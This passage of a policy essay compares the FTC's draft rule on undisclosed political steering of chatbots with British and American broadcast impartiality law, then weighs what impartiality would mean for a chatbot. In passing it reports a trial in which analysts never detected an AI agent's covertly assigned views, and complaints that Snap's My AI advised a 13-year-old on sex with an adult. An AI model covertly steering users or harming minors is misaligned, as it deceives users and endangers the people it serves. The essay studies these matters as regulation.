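Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that there is no unsteered model for the FTC to use as a baseline. A model needs post-training before it is fit for many useful tasks, and post-training requires developers to choose which answers are better. A single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but the groups think calling a whole model "accurate" makes no more sense than calling a search engine's algorithm accurate. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) adds that an uncorrected model can be less accurate. It gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because men hunted for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better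 qualified.

Sayyed has the best answer to this. A company deceives consumers when what it says about its system doesn't match how it designed it, so the FTC needs a promise to compare with the design, not a neutral model. Sayyed would limit the theory to what an investigator can verify, such as whether a chatbot followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it was supposed to. That is enough for a case against the company that lied about favouring a party. It doesn't support the FTC's broader claim that chatbot companies promise the best possible answer, because nobody can say what that would be for a question like whether to raise taxes on the wealthy.

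The critics have a stronger case on evidence. The FTC cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data to show what people expect, even though it reminds companies in the same document that they need evidence for their own claims. Public Knowledge and its partners also point out that companies promise different things in their slogans. xAI offers "unfiltered answers", while Anthropic says it trains Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure", so their customers may expect different behaviour. The ACLU sees no evidence that people expect AI to ignore anti-discrimination law, and cites a survey in which 91% of British adults said that developers and users of AI should treat people fairly. Even Sayyed thinks the 90% figure on fact-checking shows only that people rely on chatbots, not what they believe the training was for.

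Some supporters have tried to fill the gap. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, calls the proposal "an important step". It cites Pew surveys showing that about half of US adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and a study whose participants found AI-written and human-written text about equally trustworthy. These findings make the problem look more serious, but they too are mostly about reliance.

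Anthropic's trial with professional analysts comes closer to what the FTC needs. None of the 50 analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent its views, which is some evidence that people don't expect hidden steering, but this was one experiment with one kind of user. The FTC could get better evidence by ordering companies to supply information, or by surveying customers on how they read a particular company's advertisements. Sayyed recommends building such a record before the statement becomes final. The objection is a good reason to wait or to narrow the proposal, but it doesn't show that the theory is wrong.

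Jindia and colleagues complain that the FTC has abandoned its narrow, targeted cases about what products can do. They say it would now single out companies for following long-standing expert advice on correcting bias, which they do not regard as deception. The reply is that the theory penalises secrecy, so a company that prominently says it corrects for bias should be safe. That reply is less reassuring because the FTC has not applied its principle evenly. Sayyed observes that the draft's examples are politically one-sided, with references to "equity" and "left-wing ideology". A footnote also exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce legally unprotected content. The FTC says reasonable consumers wouldn't expect a chatbot to produce such content, but Sayyed objects that it exempts both without any deception analysis. Sayyed would have the FTC apply the same test to every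 undisclosed aim, so that a hidden instruction to shield Elon Musk from criticism would be as open to challenge as one to promote equity.

The claim to override state law is the weakest part of the proposal. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law but creates no duties by itself. Public Knowledge and its partners compare this one to the FCC's 2005 policy statement on internet access. The FCC tried to enforce that statement's principles against the cable company Comcast in 2008, but a federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010. The ACLU adds that courts look at the facts of each case to decide whether a state law conflicts with a federal one.

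The conflict is also hard to see, because a company could follow Colorado's law and tell its users so, and the FTC's own draft treats a prominent disclosure as a cure. Steptoe, Moriarty and Sayyed all make this point. R Street, a free-market think tank, agrees with the FTC that the growing patchwork of state rules is a problem, but it opposes letting a federal agency police the output of AI systems.

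Sayyed would replace the preemption argument with a more modest statement that obeying a state law is no defence for a company that deceives its customers. The critics can hardly object, since Public Knowledge and its partners accept that principle. The executive order that produced the deception theory needs preemption, but the theory itself doesn't depend on it.

### Enforcement so far

The FTC published the draft in the Federal Register on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 31 July. Even a final version would be guidance, so the agency would still have to win each case under Section 5. *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, points out that all but one of the draft's examples are hypothetical. The exception is an ordinary case about a company that exaggerated how well its conversational AI could replace people.

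The FTC's other AI cases are similar. It acted against DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could do a lawyer's work, and against Workado for misrepresenting the accuracy of a tool that detects AI-written text. Neither case involved a hidden political instruction. Public Knowledge and its partners wrote in July 2026 that the FTC had never investigated xAI over Grok, although Grok's record is "directly on point". They take this as a sign that the agency would enforce its policy selectively.

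The attorneys general of Utah, Texas and Arkansas have used the same kind of law against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over the safety of its My AI chatbot. Snap had said the chatbot was "designed with safety in mind". According to the complaints Moriarty describes, it gave advice on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent and suggested ways for a 13-year-old to have sex with an adult. As with a chatbot falsely presented as neutral, the legal argument is that the chatbot's behaviour contradicted an express promise.

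The FTC had earlier referred its own complaint against Snap to the Department of Justice. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, dissented, saying the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, so Ferguson may have had a good reason to treat it differently from the 2026 proposal. Moriarty still finds his dissent hard to reconcile with the proposal, which relies on a much less direct kind of promise.

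A case about political bias would also be harder to prove than the ones against Snap. A single reply about hiding drugs from a parent plainly contradicts a promise of safety, but a political lean may show up only across hundreds of answers. Investigators would still have to prove the company intended the bias.

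## How impartiality rules for broadcasters work and how they have been enforced

Under Britain's duty of "due impartiality", a television channel has to give its viewers other views even if it admits to a political lean. American radio and television stations had a similar duty until 1987. Such a duty goes further than deception law, which a company that openly sells a conservative chatbot is unlikely to break because its customers get what it promised.

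### Why broadcasters and not newspapers

Two stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so governments allotted frequencies by licence. There were never enough for everyone who wanted one. A licence holder was using something valuable that the state had denied to others, so the state could argue that the holder owed balance in return. This argument didn't apply to newspapers, because someone who hated the local paper could, at least in principle, start another. England had also stopped licensing printed works in 1695, so Parliament had no licence to attach conditions to.

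Legislators also worried about broadcasters' influence. For decades a handful of channels reached most of the population at once, including children and half-attentive adults at home, whereas people who bought a partisan newspaper usually knew its politics. The US Supreme Court accepted the scarcity of frequencies as a reason to regulate broadcasters in 1969 and refused to allow a comparable duty on newspapers in 1974.

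The scarcity of radio frequencies is a much less convincing reason for impartiality rules now that viewers have hundreds of channels. American regulators treated the growth in outlets as a reason to drop their rule. Britain kept its rule and now defends it mainly on the grounds that it benefits public debate. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, quotes a 2020 High Court judgment that exempting a single programme from the duty "would severely harm the quality of political discourse". That argument doesn't depend on scarcity, but it makes it harder to explain why British newspapers can be as partisan as they like.

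### What "due" allows

The Communications Act 2003 makes Ofcom, the British communications regulator, responsible for setting and enforcing standards for programmes. The Act requires that news be "presented with due impartiality" (reprinted in Ofcom, 2019). Section 320 extends the duty to other programmes that deal with political or industrial controversy or current public policy.

Ofcom defines "due" in its Broadcasting Code as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". Broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time or air every argument. A report on a new vaccine, for example, doesn't need to give half its time to someone who opposes vaccination. The balance required depends on the subject, the kind of programme and channel, the audience's likely expectations, and how clearly the broadcaster signals its approach.

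The Code also treats speakers differently. If Parliament were debating a tax on the wealthy, these rules would apply:

| Who is speaking | What they may do on the tax |
|---|---|
| The company that holds the licence | Express no opinion at all on its own channel |
| A newsreader or reporter in a news programme | Report the dispute without favouring a side |
| The presenter of a discussion programme | Argue for or against the tax, if the programme or series adequately represents other views |
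| The presenter of a "personal view" programme | The same, if the programme tells the audience at the start that it is a personal view |
| A local radio station | Air opinions, if its output as a whole doesn't give one side undue prominence |

The strictest of these rules bans licence holders from broadcasting their own opinions. The owner of a television channel cannot have the channel take a position on the tax, even though a newspaper owner can order an editorial against it.

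For ordinary controversies, a broadcaster can achieve balance over a series of programmes. On major ones, usually matters of national importance, it must include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" in each programme or in "clearly linked and timely" ones. A station can therefore employ opinionated hosts, and Barnett accepts that Ofcom has reasonably been flexible with those that are even-handed across their schedule, such as the talk radio station LBC. But the Code doesn't specify how many opposing voices are enough or how soon they must appear, so Ofcom has to judge each case.

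### From complaint to penalty

Anyone can complain to Ofcom about a programme, but complaints about BBC programmes must normally go to the BBC first. Ofcom groups complaints about the same programme into a case and decides whether it raises a substantial issue under the Code. If so, it investigates, hears from the broadcaster and publishes a decision. For most breaches, the embarrassment of a public finding is the only penalty. If a breach is serious, deliberate or repeated, Ofcom can make the broadcaster air a summary of the decision, fine it or, in the worst cases, revoke its licence. The maximum fine for most commercial channels is £250,000 or 5% of revenue, whichever is greater.

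Few complaints get far. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025) gives figures for eight large broadcasters from January 2020, or from June 2021 for GB News, until April 2025:

| Broadcaster | Cases | Investigations | Breaches | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITV | 65,155 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| BBC | 9,966 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Channel 4 | 9,017 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Sky News | 7,682 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| GB News | 4,058 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
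| Channel 5 | 3,009 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| LBC | 2,454 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| TalkTV | 882 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

In total, 102,223 cases over more than five years led to 53 investigations, or about one in 1,900, and one sanction. The table covers every rule in the Code, including those on offence and the protection of children, so only some of these cases concern impartiality.

Across all broadcasters, Ofcom closed 72,442 complaints in the year to March 2025, completed 57 investigations and found 33 breaches. The following year, it closed 65,968 complaints, completed 25 investigations and found 14 cases in breach. The eight large broadcasters faced only 53 investigations in five years, so most of Ofcom's investigations must concern smaller channels.

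These ratios make Ofcom look more passive than it is. Walsh, Perkins and Modell report in *More than half of ITV complaints were about one show* that Ofcom upheld only 0.03% of the 33,108 complaints it received between January and August 2025. But more than half of the complaints about ITV concerned *Love Island*, a dating show, and Ofcom rejected all of them. A viral clip can produce thousands of complaints about one programme that broke no rule. The fall in completed investigations, from 57 to 25 in a year, is harder to dismiss, because complaints fell by only 9%.

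### RT

In March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury, and the British government blamed Russia. Over the next six weeks, the Russian state-funded news channel RT covered the poisoning and the war in Syria in ways that alarmed Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator. Ofcom's slides list ten investigations into RT's news and current affairs programmes under the impartiality rules on major matters. In December 2018 Ofcom found that seven of the ten programmes had broken those rules, and in July 2019 it fined RT £200,000.

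RT argued in court that it could present only the Russian version of events because other British media had already given audiences the British government's version. The High Court rejected this in March 2020. A broadcaster has to achieve balance on its own service, even if the rest of the media is one-sided. RT's argument has some merit, since viewers do get news from more than one place, but accepting it would have let every channel justify its slant by pointing to another's.

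RT kept its licence after that fine but lost it in 2022. On 23 February, the day before Russia invaded Ukraine, the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, asked Ofcom to look into RT. Ofcom opened 29 investigations into the impartiality of RT's coverage of the war. On 18 March, before completing them, it revoked the licence on the separate ground that RT's owner was not "fit and proper" to hold one, citing the owner's state funding and new Russian laws that made independent reporting on the war a crime. European sanctions had already taken RT off British screens.

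Ofcom took more than a year to fine RT for its coverage in 2018 but less than a month to remove its licence in 2022. In the faster process, Ofcom examined who controlled the channel, which it could establish from a few documents, rather than whether 29 programmes had given due weight to other views. Defenders can fairly say that Ofcom stopped a hostile state from running a British news channel in wartime. Still, it is uncomfortable that Ofcom imposed the harshest penalty without a finished impartiality case, weeks after a minister's request.

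### GB News

GB News, a domestic channel launched in June 2021, is a much harder test of the impartiality rules. Wilkins (2025) notes in *High Court overturns Ofcom’s decisions on breach of due impartiality rules* that the channel is distinctive for hiring prominent politicians to host current affairs programmes. One was Jacob Rees-Mogg, who presented *State of the Nation* while he was a Conservative member of Parliament.

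Under Rule 5.3 of the Code, no politician may act as a newsreader, interviewer or reporter "in any news programmes", except in exceptional circumstances. In 2023 Rees-Mogg twice interrupted his GB News show with breaking news. In March 2024 Ofcom found that he had acted as a newsreader and that GB News had therefore broken both that rule and the general duty of impartiality in news. Stanley, who watched one of the broadcasts live, recalls in *A fine old mess* (2026) no significant comment from Rees-Mogg on the announcement he had just read out.

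GB News took Ofcom to court and won. Tobitt (2025) reports in *GB News wins Ofcom judicial review* that the judge found an "error of law". Ofcom (2025) explains that, under the ruling, news and current affairs are separate legal categories and no programme can belong to both. *State of the Nation* was a current affairs programme, so Rule 5.3 didn't apply to it, even while the presenter was reading the news. The general duty still applied, and the court sent the two decisions back for Ofcom to reconsider on that basis.

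Ofcom (2025) chose not to reinvestigate, and in March 2025 it also withdrew three other breach decisions against GB News. The table above lists eight breaches by the channel. Ofcom compiled those figures after the ruling but does not say whether they include the five quashed and withdrawn decisions. If they do, only three of the eight still stand.

Ofcom then proposed rewriting Rule 5.3 to cover politicians presenting news in any type of programme. Broadcasters largely opposed the change, and many respondents thought it would effectively ban politicians from presenting anything. In October 2025 Ofcom left the rule as it was and issued new guidance. When an MP presents news outside a news programme, Ofcom will now probably consider the presenter's position as an MP, the subject and the MP's views on it when deciding whether the news was duly impartial. GB News (2025) welcomed the decision.

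GB News's only fine was for a different programme, *People's Forum: The Prime Minister*. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak answered questions from a studio audience on the programme on 12 February 2024, with an election due within a year. More than 500 people complained. In May Ofcom found that Sunak had a "mostly uncontested platform" to promote his government's record. It delayed the penalty because of the election, then fined the channel £100,000 in October.

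RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) reports that Mrs Justice Collins Rice rejected GB News's defence on 4 December 2026. GB News had said that the programme was to be the first of a series with different party leaders, which the Code allows, and that Labour put its own appearance on hold after Ofcom announced an investigation. If so, the investigation may have prevented the balance that Ofcom found lacking. But the judge found that GB News should have had another way to comply: "There was no plan B." She had ruled against Ofcom in 2025. Crane (2026), in *Anya Proops KC, Christopher Knight KC, David Glen and Raphael Hogarth*, adds that she refused permission to challenge the fine itself. GB News is considering an appeal.

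| Programmes | Broadcast | Breach decision | Fine | High Court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT, seven programmes | March and April 2018 | December 2018 | £200,000 | Upheld, March 2020 |
| GB News, *State of the Nation* | 2023 | March 2024 | None | Quashed, February 2025 |
| GB News, *People's Forum* | February 2024 | May 2024 | £100,000 | Upheld, December 2026 |

Ofcom reached its decision on the Sunak programme fairly quickly, in about three months. Most of the time after that was taken up by court proceedings. Parke, in *GB News loses High Court bid to block Ofcom sanction*, reports that the channel failed to halt the penalty process but got permission to challenge the breach finding. By the time it lost that challenge, Sunak had been out of office for more than two years. The ruling had no practical benefit for viewers who saw the programme before the election, but other broadcasters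 now know that they need a fallback if they plan a follow-up programme.

### Too little enforcement or too much

Barnett, an adviser to Parliament on broadcasting, thinks Ofcom has let GB News become an openly right-wing channel in breach of the 2003 Act. Chris Banatvala, Ofcom's founding director of standards, agrees. He and Stewart Purvis, another former Ofcom executive, examined a week of GB News's evening programmes and found that 39 of the 42 subjects were news events of the day. *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News* (Mortimer, 2026) reports Banatvala's complaint that Ofcom invented a distinction between news and current affairs which lets partisan politicians present what are effectively news shows.

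The count shows that the label "current affairs" is a poor guide to a programme's subject, but it doesn't measure how one-sided the programmes were. Barnett's claim that the distinction doesn't exist in law is also hard to reconcile with the High Court's 2025 ruling, which relied on that distinction, though the judge was interpreting Ofcom's own rule. Parliament's requirement applies to news "in whatever form", so Ofcom could probably write a tighter rule.

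Britain is unusual in having serving politicians present news or current affairs on national television. *Politician Presenters* (Painter, 2026) surveyed media regulators in 37 European countries, and only those in Iceland and Malta could point to an example. Of the 37 countries, 34 prevent or substantially restrict the practice. Painter takes no position on whether Britain should do the same.

A more serious criticism is that Ofcom is inconsistent. It punished GB News for not challenging Sunak enough, yet The New World's *How Ofcom let GB News corrupt British media* complains that Ofcom did not even investigate a GB News interview in which President Trump called climate change a "hoax" and went unchallenged on air. Ofcom may have a good reason to treat a foreign president differently from a prime minister months before a British election, but the article argues that it hasn't clearly explained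 one. Ofcom published 142 editorial decisions in 2019 and 36 in the year before the article appeared, so outsiders have fewer explanations to compare.

Outsiders can't easily check consistency from the underlying records either. Someone asked Ofcom for any internal summary of recurring problems in the news and current affairs output of five large broadcasters, but Ofcom couldn't locate one (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It also refused to give unpublished details of open investigations, because the Communications Act restricts what it can disclose about a business.

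Other people think that Ofcom has been too harsh. Tettenborn (2025), in *Ofcom’s vendetta against GB News has got to stop*, regards the Rees-Mogg cases as persecution over two brief news flashes. The courts now hear complaints that Ofcom is too strict and complaints that it is too lenient. In November 2026 a campaign group got permission to challenge Ofcom's refusal to investigate TalkTV over its coverage of transgender people. According to Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026), one of the group's arguments is that presenters repeated the same views so often that they undermined due impartiality. These opposing complaints suggest that the word "due" is open enough to interpretation for people on either side to believe that the law supports them, though they don't prove that Ofcom has found the right balance.

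### The Fairness Doctrine

In 1949 the FCC, the US broadcasting regulator, set out what became known as the Fairness Doctrine. It required stations to devote some airtime to controversial issues of public importance and to give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views on them. As in Britain, the views didn't need equal time or a place in the same programme, and the station could choose who would speak. The FCC later added a stricter rule for personal attacks, which required a station to notify the person attacked and offer them time to reply.

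The FCC relied on listeners' complaints rather than monitoring stations itself. A listener had to identify the issue and give grounds for believing that the station's programming as a whole had been unfair, and few people had listened to enough of a station's output to do that. When a complaint succeeded, the FCC usually ordered the station to air the missing view. Its ultimate threat was to refuse to renew the station's licence.

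Stations very seldom lost a licence for breaking the fairness doctrine. The clearest case is WXUR, a station in Media, Pennsylvania, controlled by a seminary led by the fundamentalist preacher Carl McIntire. Local religious and civic groups opposed its renewal because of one-sided programmes and attacks on minorities. An FCC hearing examiner recommended renewal, but the commissioners refused it in 1970. They found that the station had broken the doctrine and the personal-attack rule, and had misled them about the programmes it planned. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1972, although not all the judges accepted the fairness ground, and WXUR went off the air in 1973. In 1969, a court also threw out the licence renewal of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, after years of complaints that it shut out Black viewers and supporters of civil rights.

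WLBT is the best example of what the doctrine's supporters valued, since about 45% of the people in its service area were Black. But politicians could exploit complaints. In *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976), the former CBS News president Fred Friendly quoted Bill Ruder, a Kennedy administration official, on a Democratic plan to "challenge and harass the right-wing broadcasters". The organisers hoped that answering complaints would become so expensive that stations would drop the programmes, even if the complaints failed.

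By 1985, after a long inquiry, the FCC had concluded that the doctrine discouraged the coverage of controversial issues it was meant to encourage. A station that aired a programme for or against nuclear power might have to find and air a reply, perhaps free of charge, and pay lawyers if anyone complained. It could avoid almost all of that risk by ignoring the subject. The duty to cover controversial issues should have prevented this, but the FCC hardly ever enforced it. The best-known exception came in 1976, when the FCC told a West Virginia station to cover strip mining.

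The finding relied heavily on broadcasters' own accounts of programmes they had dropped or avoided. Broadcasters had an obvious interest in getting rid of the rule, and programmes that were never made are hard to count. But the rule's design plainly gave them an incentive to avoid some subjects, and only they could have known why they dropped one. In 1987 Congress passed a bill to write the doctrine into law, President Reagan vetoed it, and the FCC abolished the doctrine that August.

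### Radio after repeal

If the doctrine had suppressed talk about public affairs, as the FCC had found, there should have been more of it after the repeal. The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tested this in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), using records of radio stations' formats. The share of AM stations with an informational format, such as news or talk, rose from roughly 7% in 1987 to 28% in 1995. Hazlett and Sosa concluded that the doctrine had held such programming back.

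The timing fits, but AM radio was also changing for other reasons. Music listeners had been moving to FM, which sounds better, so AM stations needed programming that depended less on sound quality. Satellites made it cheap to send one talk show to hundreds of stations, and Rush Limbaugh's show began national syndication in 1988. FM stations had been subject to the same doctrine but turned to talk much less, which suggests that AM's particular troubles explain a good part of the growth.

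These explanations are compatible. A struggling AM station might have wanted a cheap national talk show, and after repeal it could carry three hours of Limbaugh without worrying about having to air a reply. The data are consistent with the doctrine having deterred some programmes, but they can't show how many.

Station formats also don't measure balance. A station that switched from music to Rush Limbaugh counted as a gain in informational programming, whether or not its listeners ever heard the other side. The FCC had wanted stations to air more controversy and a wider range of views, but Hazlett and Sosa's figures mainly measure the amount of talk. Someone who cares most about hearing both sides on one station could accept all their figures and still regret the repeal of the fairness doctrine.

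### The FCC since 2025

After the Fairness Doctrine ended, the FCC still had two narrower tools. Its news-distortion policy targets stations that deliberately falsify or slant news about a significant event. The FCC has traditionally required evidence from outside the broadcast, such as a memo or testimony from an employee, because it didn't want to judge news by what appeared on screen. Under the equal-time rule, which comes from the Communications Act of 1934, if a station gives airtime to a candidate, rivals for the same office can demand an equal opportunity. Since 1959 Congress has exempted genuine news programmes, including news interviews.

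In January 2025 the outgoing FCC chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, dismissed complaints against ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox stations. Within days Brendan Carr, whom President Trump had chosen to succeed her, revived the complaints about ABC, CBS and NBC but not the one about Fox. The CBS complaint alleged distortion because the network had broadcast different parts of one answer by Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, on two programmes. CBS gave the FCC the full transcript and said it had edited the interview normally.

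The network's parent company, Paramount, also needed the FCC's approval for a merger. In July 2025 it paid $16 million to settle a private lawsuit by Trump over the same interview, and the FCC approved the merger later that month. The buyer, Skydance, promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias. Nobody has proved that the settlement led to the approval. But there had been no finding that CBS distorted the news, and it is hard to imagine Paramount making its concessions if it had not needed the FCC's approval.

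Something similar happened in September 2025, when Carr publicly criticised remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk and suggested that stations could lose their licences. ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours and restored it within a week, after a public outcry. Two months later, a group of former FCC officials asked the agency to abolish the news-distortion policy. Techdirt's *Former FCC Officials Push To Kill Dated ‘News Distortion’ Rule* (2025), a fiercely critical account, says the administration used the policy to "bully" CBS and ABC.

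Carr then turned to the equal-time rule. Broadcasters had long treated talk-show interviews as exempt, partly because of a 2006 FCC staff ruling about *The Tonight Show*. In January 2026 the FCC warned them not to assume this, and soon afterwards it opened an inquiry into *The View*, a daytime talk show on ABC. Carr has a legal argument, since an exemption for one programme doesn't automatically cover another, and a talk show can be a valuable advertisement for a candidate. Jacobson (2026), in *Carr's FCC ABCs*, quotes Carr as saying, "We're going to follow the facts and the law wherever they take us."

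The FCC's enforcement has so far been uneven. *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) contrasts the treatment of late-night television with that of talk radio, which is largely conservative and also covered by the equal-time rule. Techdirt's *Brendan Carr Can’t Explain Why ‘Equal Time’ Rule Doesn’t Apply* (2026) makes the same complaint more angrily. A regulator can't pursue every case, but the FCC had already followed the same pattern in 2025, when it revived old complaints and left one network alone.

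ABC settled an earlier lawsuit by Trump, but it has resisted this time. National Memo's *ABC v. Carr* (2026) reports that in May the network gave notice that it was ready for a long fight. ABC also campaigned for viewers' support to keep its exemption. By June the FCC was taking public comments, and Masnick and Bode, in *equal time rule*, urged readers to submit comments opposing what they saw as retaliation.

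The inquiry was already affecting the programme. Tani (2026), in *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, found that the show had cut its bookings of candidates since February. The FCC itself described a similar effect in 1985. The rule is supposed to get more candidates on the air, but a broadcaster can avoid trouble by inviting none. Because the inquiry itself burdens ABC, it can have this effect even if the case is weak and the FCC never rules against the network.

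### What defenders of the British system can show

British enforcement hasn't produced a comparable retreat, at least in public. GB News still employs politicians as presenters and says that *People's Forum* will return in 2027. Its chief executive took comfort that Ofcom and the court accepted that the format could comply in principle. Broadcasters may quietly drop other programmes, but nobody has measured that. Still, a £100,000 fine after a reasoned decision is a very different threat from the loss of a merger. Critics such as Barnett would say the problem is that broadcasters don't fear enforcement enough.

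The courts also act as a check on Ofcom. The same judge quashed two of its decisions in 2025 and upheld another in 2026, each time by comparing what the broadcaster had done with a written rule. CBS and ABC made their concessions in 2025 before there was any decision for a court to review. When a regulator has to publish findings to enforce a rule, broadcasters can appeal against them, though an appeal may take years.

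Defenders of the impartiality rules often point to trust. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2024, about six in ten British respondents said they trusted BBC News, and nearly as many trusted ITV and Channel 4. Fewer than one in five trusted *The Sun*, a tabloid with no duty of impartiality. The impartiality rule is one of the main legal differences between British broadcasters and the popular press.

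These outlets differ in more than their impartiality duty, though. The BBC has public funding, a century of history and a large staff of reporters. Some newspapers without any such duty, such as the *Financial Times*, are also widely trusted, while GB News has the same duty as ITV but is trusted much less. About a third of people trusted the news overall in both Britain and the United States, which dropped its rule decades ago. The figures fit the claim that impartiality helps a broadcaster earn trust, but they don't show that a legal duty creates that trust.

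Britain's protection against political use of these rules depends partly on restraint. Ministers appoint Ofcom's chair, and in October 2026 the current one, Ian Cheshire, told critics of GB News that they should "set up a left-wing version". This alarmed Barnett, because the law requires balance within each service, not a choice of partisan channels. The Labour government is now "exploring what action to take" about MPs, most of them from rival parties, who present programmes on GB News. Tighter rules may well be justified, and most of Europe has them. But they would also limit a platform that the government's opponents use, so Ofcom would need to show the public that it applied them equally to a Labour politician with a show.

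## What an impartiality duty would require of a chatbot

The oldest reason for requiring balance from broadcasters, the scarcity of radio frequencies, doesn't apply to chatbots, but some of the other reasons do, at least for the most popular ones. But "impartial" can mean several things when a machine answers questions one person at a time, and a chatbot can pass a test based on one meaning and fail a test based on another.

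### How well the broadcasting reasons fit

Anyone with a little money can rent a model, write a system prompt and open a chatbot. But only a handful of companies make the leading models, and many smaller chatbots run on them. Abiri worries about this concentration, and argues that three or four global technology companies now dominate a public sphere that many local media organisations used to share. This concern is real, but concentration is different from scarcity, since governments allotted frequencies to broadcasters but did not give OpenAI its users. Competition law is a more natural remedy for concentration, which Abiri also recommends.

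Legislators also feared the reach of television. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that in Britain, before the local elections of May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote, and one in seven were open to doing so. Chatbots don't yet have the dominance that a few television channels had in 1960, but they already reach many voters.

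Television also brought opinions into people's homes without their asking. Chatbot users ask for their answers and can then request the other side, which television viewers couldn't do. This weakens the case for an impartiality duty. But users don't ask for a slant that the operator secretly added, and they seldom request the other side of an answer that looks complete.

The case is stronger because the answers are private. When a channel misleads its audience, its rivals and critics can watch the programme and reply, but they can't reply to an answer that only one person received. Chatbots also remember earlier conversations and adapt to the user, and Abiri expects this to produce narrower echo chambers than social media did.

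The Algorithms+Elections Project tested for such an effect just before the November 2026 US midterms. In five states, 160 ChatGPT users asked the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which answers were personalised. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, about a tenth of a point on that scale.

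The lean was far too small to count as an echo chamber, and the results are preliminary. But it seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their tone and sources hardly changed, and no user could have spotted it from a single reply.

Competition might solve these problems without a duty of impartiality. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that chatbots compete with each other and with every other source of information, and that this competition can sufficiently reduce some risks, including bias and misinformation. Zhang thinks regulators have a long record of overreacting to new communications technology, and opposes content bans, licences and rules on training data. But Zhang supports measures against concentration in the industry, as well as well-designed transparency rules and audits, which help competition work.

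Abiri and Zhang both worry about concentrated power, but they disagree about what public debate needs. If half the country used an openly conservative chatbot and the other half an openly liberal one, the market would be working by Zhang's argument, because anyone could switch, but failing by Abiri's, because the two halves would no longer have sources that both trusted. British television law is closer to Abiri's view, since RT could not excuse its slant by pointing to other channels.

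Zhang's argument depends on users noticing a slant and leaving because of it, but the analysts in Anthropic's trial never suspected any steering. It also depends on rivals leaning in different directions, and several tests have found that most leading models lean the same way. Competition is therefore a good remedy for open partisanship but a poor one for secret instructions. The reasons for requiring impartiality of broadcasters have little force for a bank's help desk or a party's campaign bot. They are strongest for the political answers that the few most popular general chatbots give by default.

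### Four meanings of impartiality

Many American states require voters to show identification. Supporters say this prevents fraud, while opponents say it stops eligible people from voting. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Are voter-ID laws a good idea?"

Under a rule of equal treatment, an investigator would need more than that one answer. The investigator might ask for one speech in favour of a strict law and another against it, then compare them. The speeches should be equally polished, offer evidence of similar strength and contain about the same number of caveats.

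A rule of fair summary can apply to a single answer, requiring the chatbot to give each side's case in terms that side would accept. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls this ability passing the "Ideological Turing Test". In an answer about requiring documents to vote, supporters might want the chatbot to mention public confidence in elections, and opponents the citizens who have no suitable document and would lose a day's pay to get one.

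A third kind of rule would forbid the chatbot to give an opinion. It could explain the laws but not say whether it supported them. A stricter version would have it decline the subject altogether, which is impartial only if it declines for every side. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared how models treat opposing countries in international conflicts, and found that some rejected the premise of a scenario when it concerned one country but accepted it for the other. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3.5 did this in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. A chatbot could also favour a side without expressing an opinion if it wrote a speech for voter ID but refused to write one against it.

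Finally, a rule could require chatbots to represent evidence accurately. The economists Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons followed American voters from 2008 to 2018 and found that strict ID laws did not reduce turnout, overall or among any racial group. They also found no effect on fraud. Given their margin of error, they can't rule out a fall in turnout of up to three percentage points. But if their findings are right, a chatbot would have to tell users that opponents of these laws exaggerate the harm and supporters exaggerate the benefit.

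These rules conflict even on this fairly simple question.

| Rule | What the chatbot does | Where it runs into another rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Writes equally strong speeches for and against | Both speeches may rely on claims about fraud or turnout that the evidence doesn't support |
| Fair summary | Gives each side's case in its own terms | If it corrects a side's claims, that side may call the summary unfair |
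| No opinion | Describes the laws without a verdict | It may treat "Do these laws cut turnout?" as a matter of opinion and withhold the findings |
| Fidelity to evidence | Reports the findings on turnout and fraud | No finding can settle how to weigh public confidence against the risk of excluding someone |

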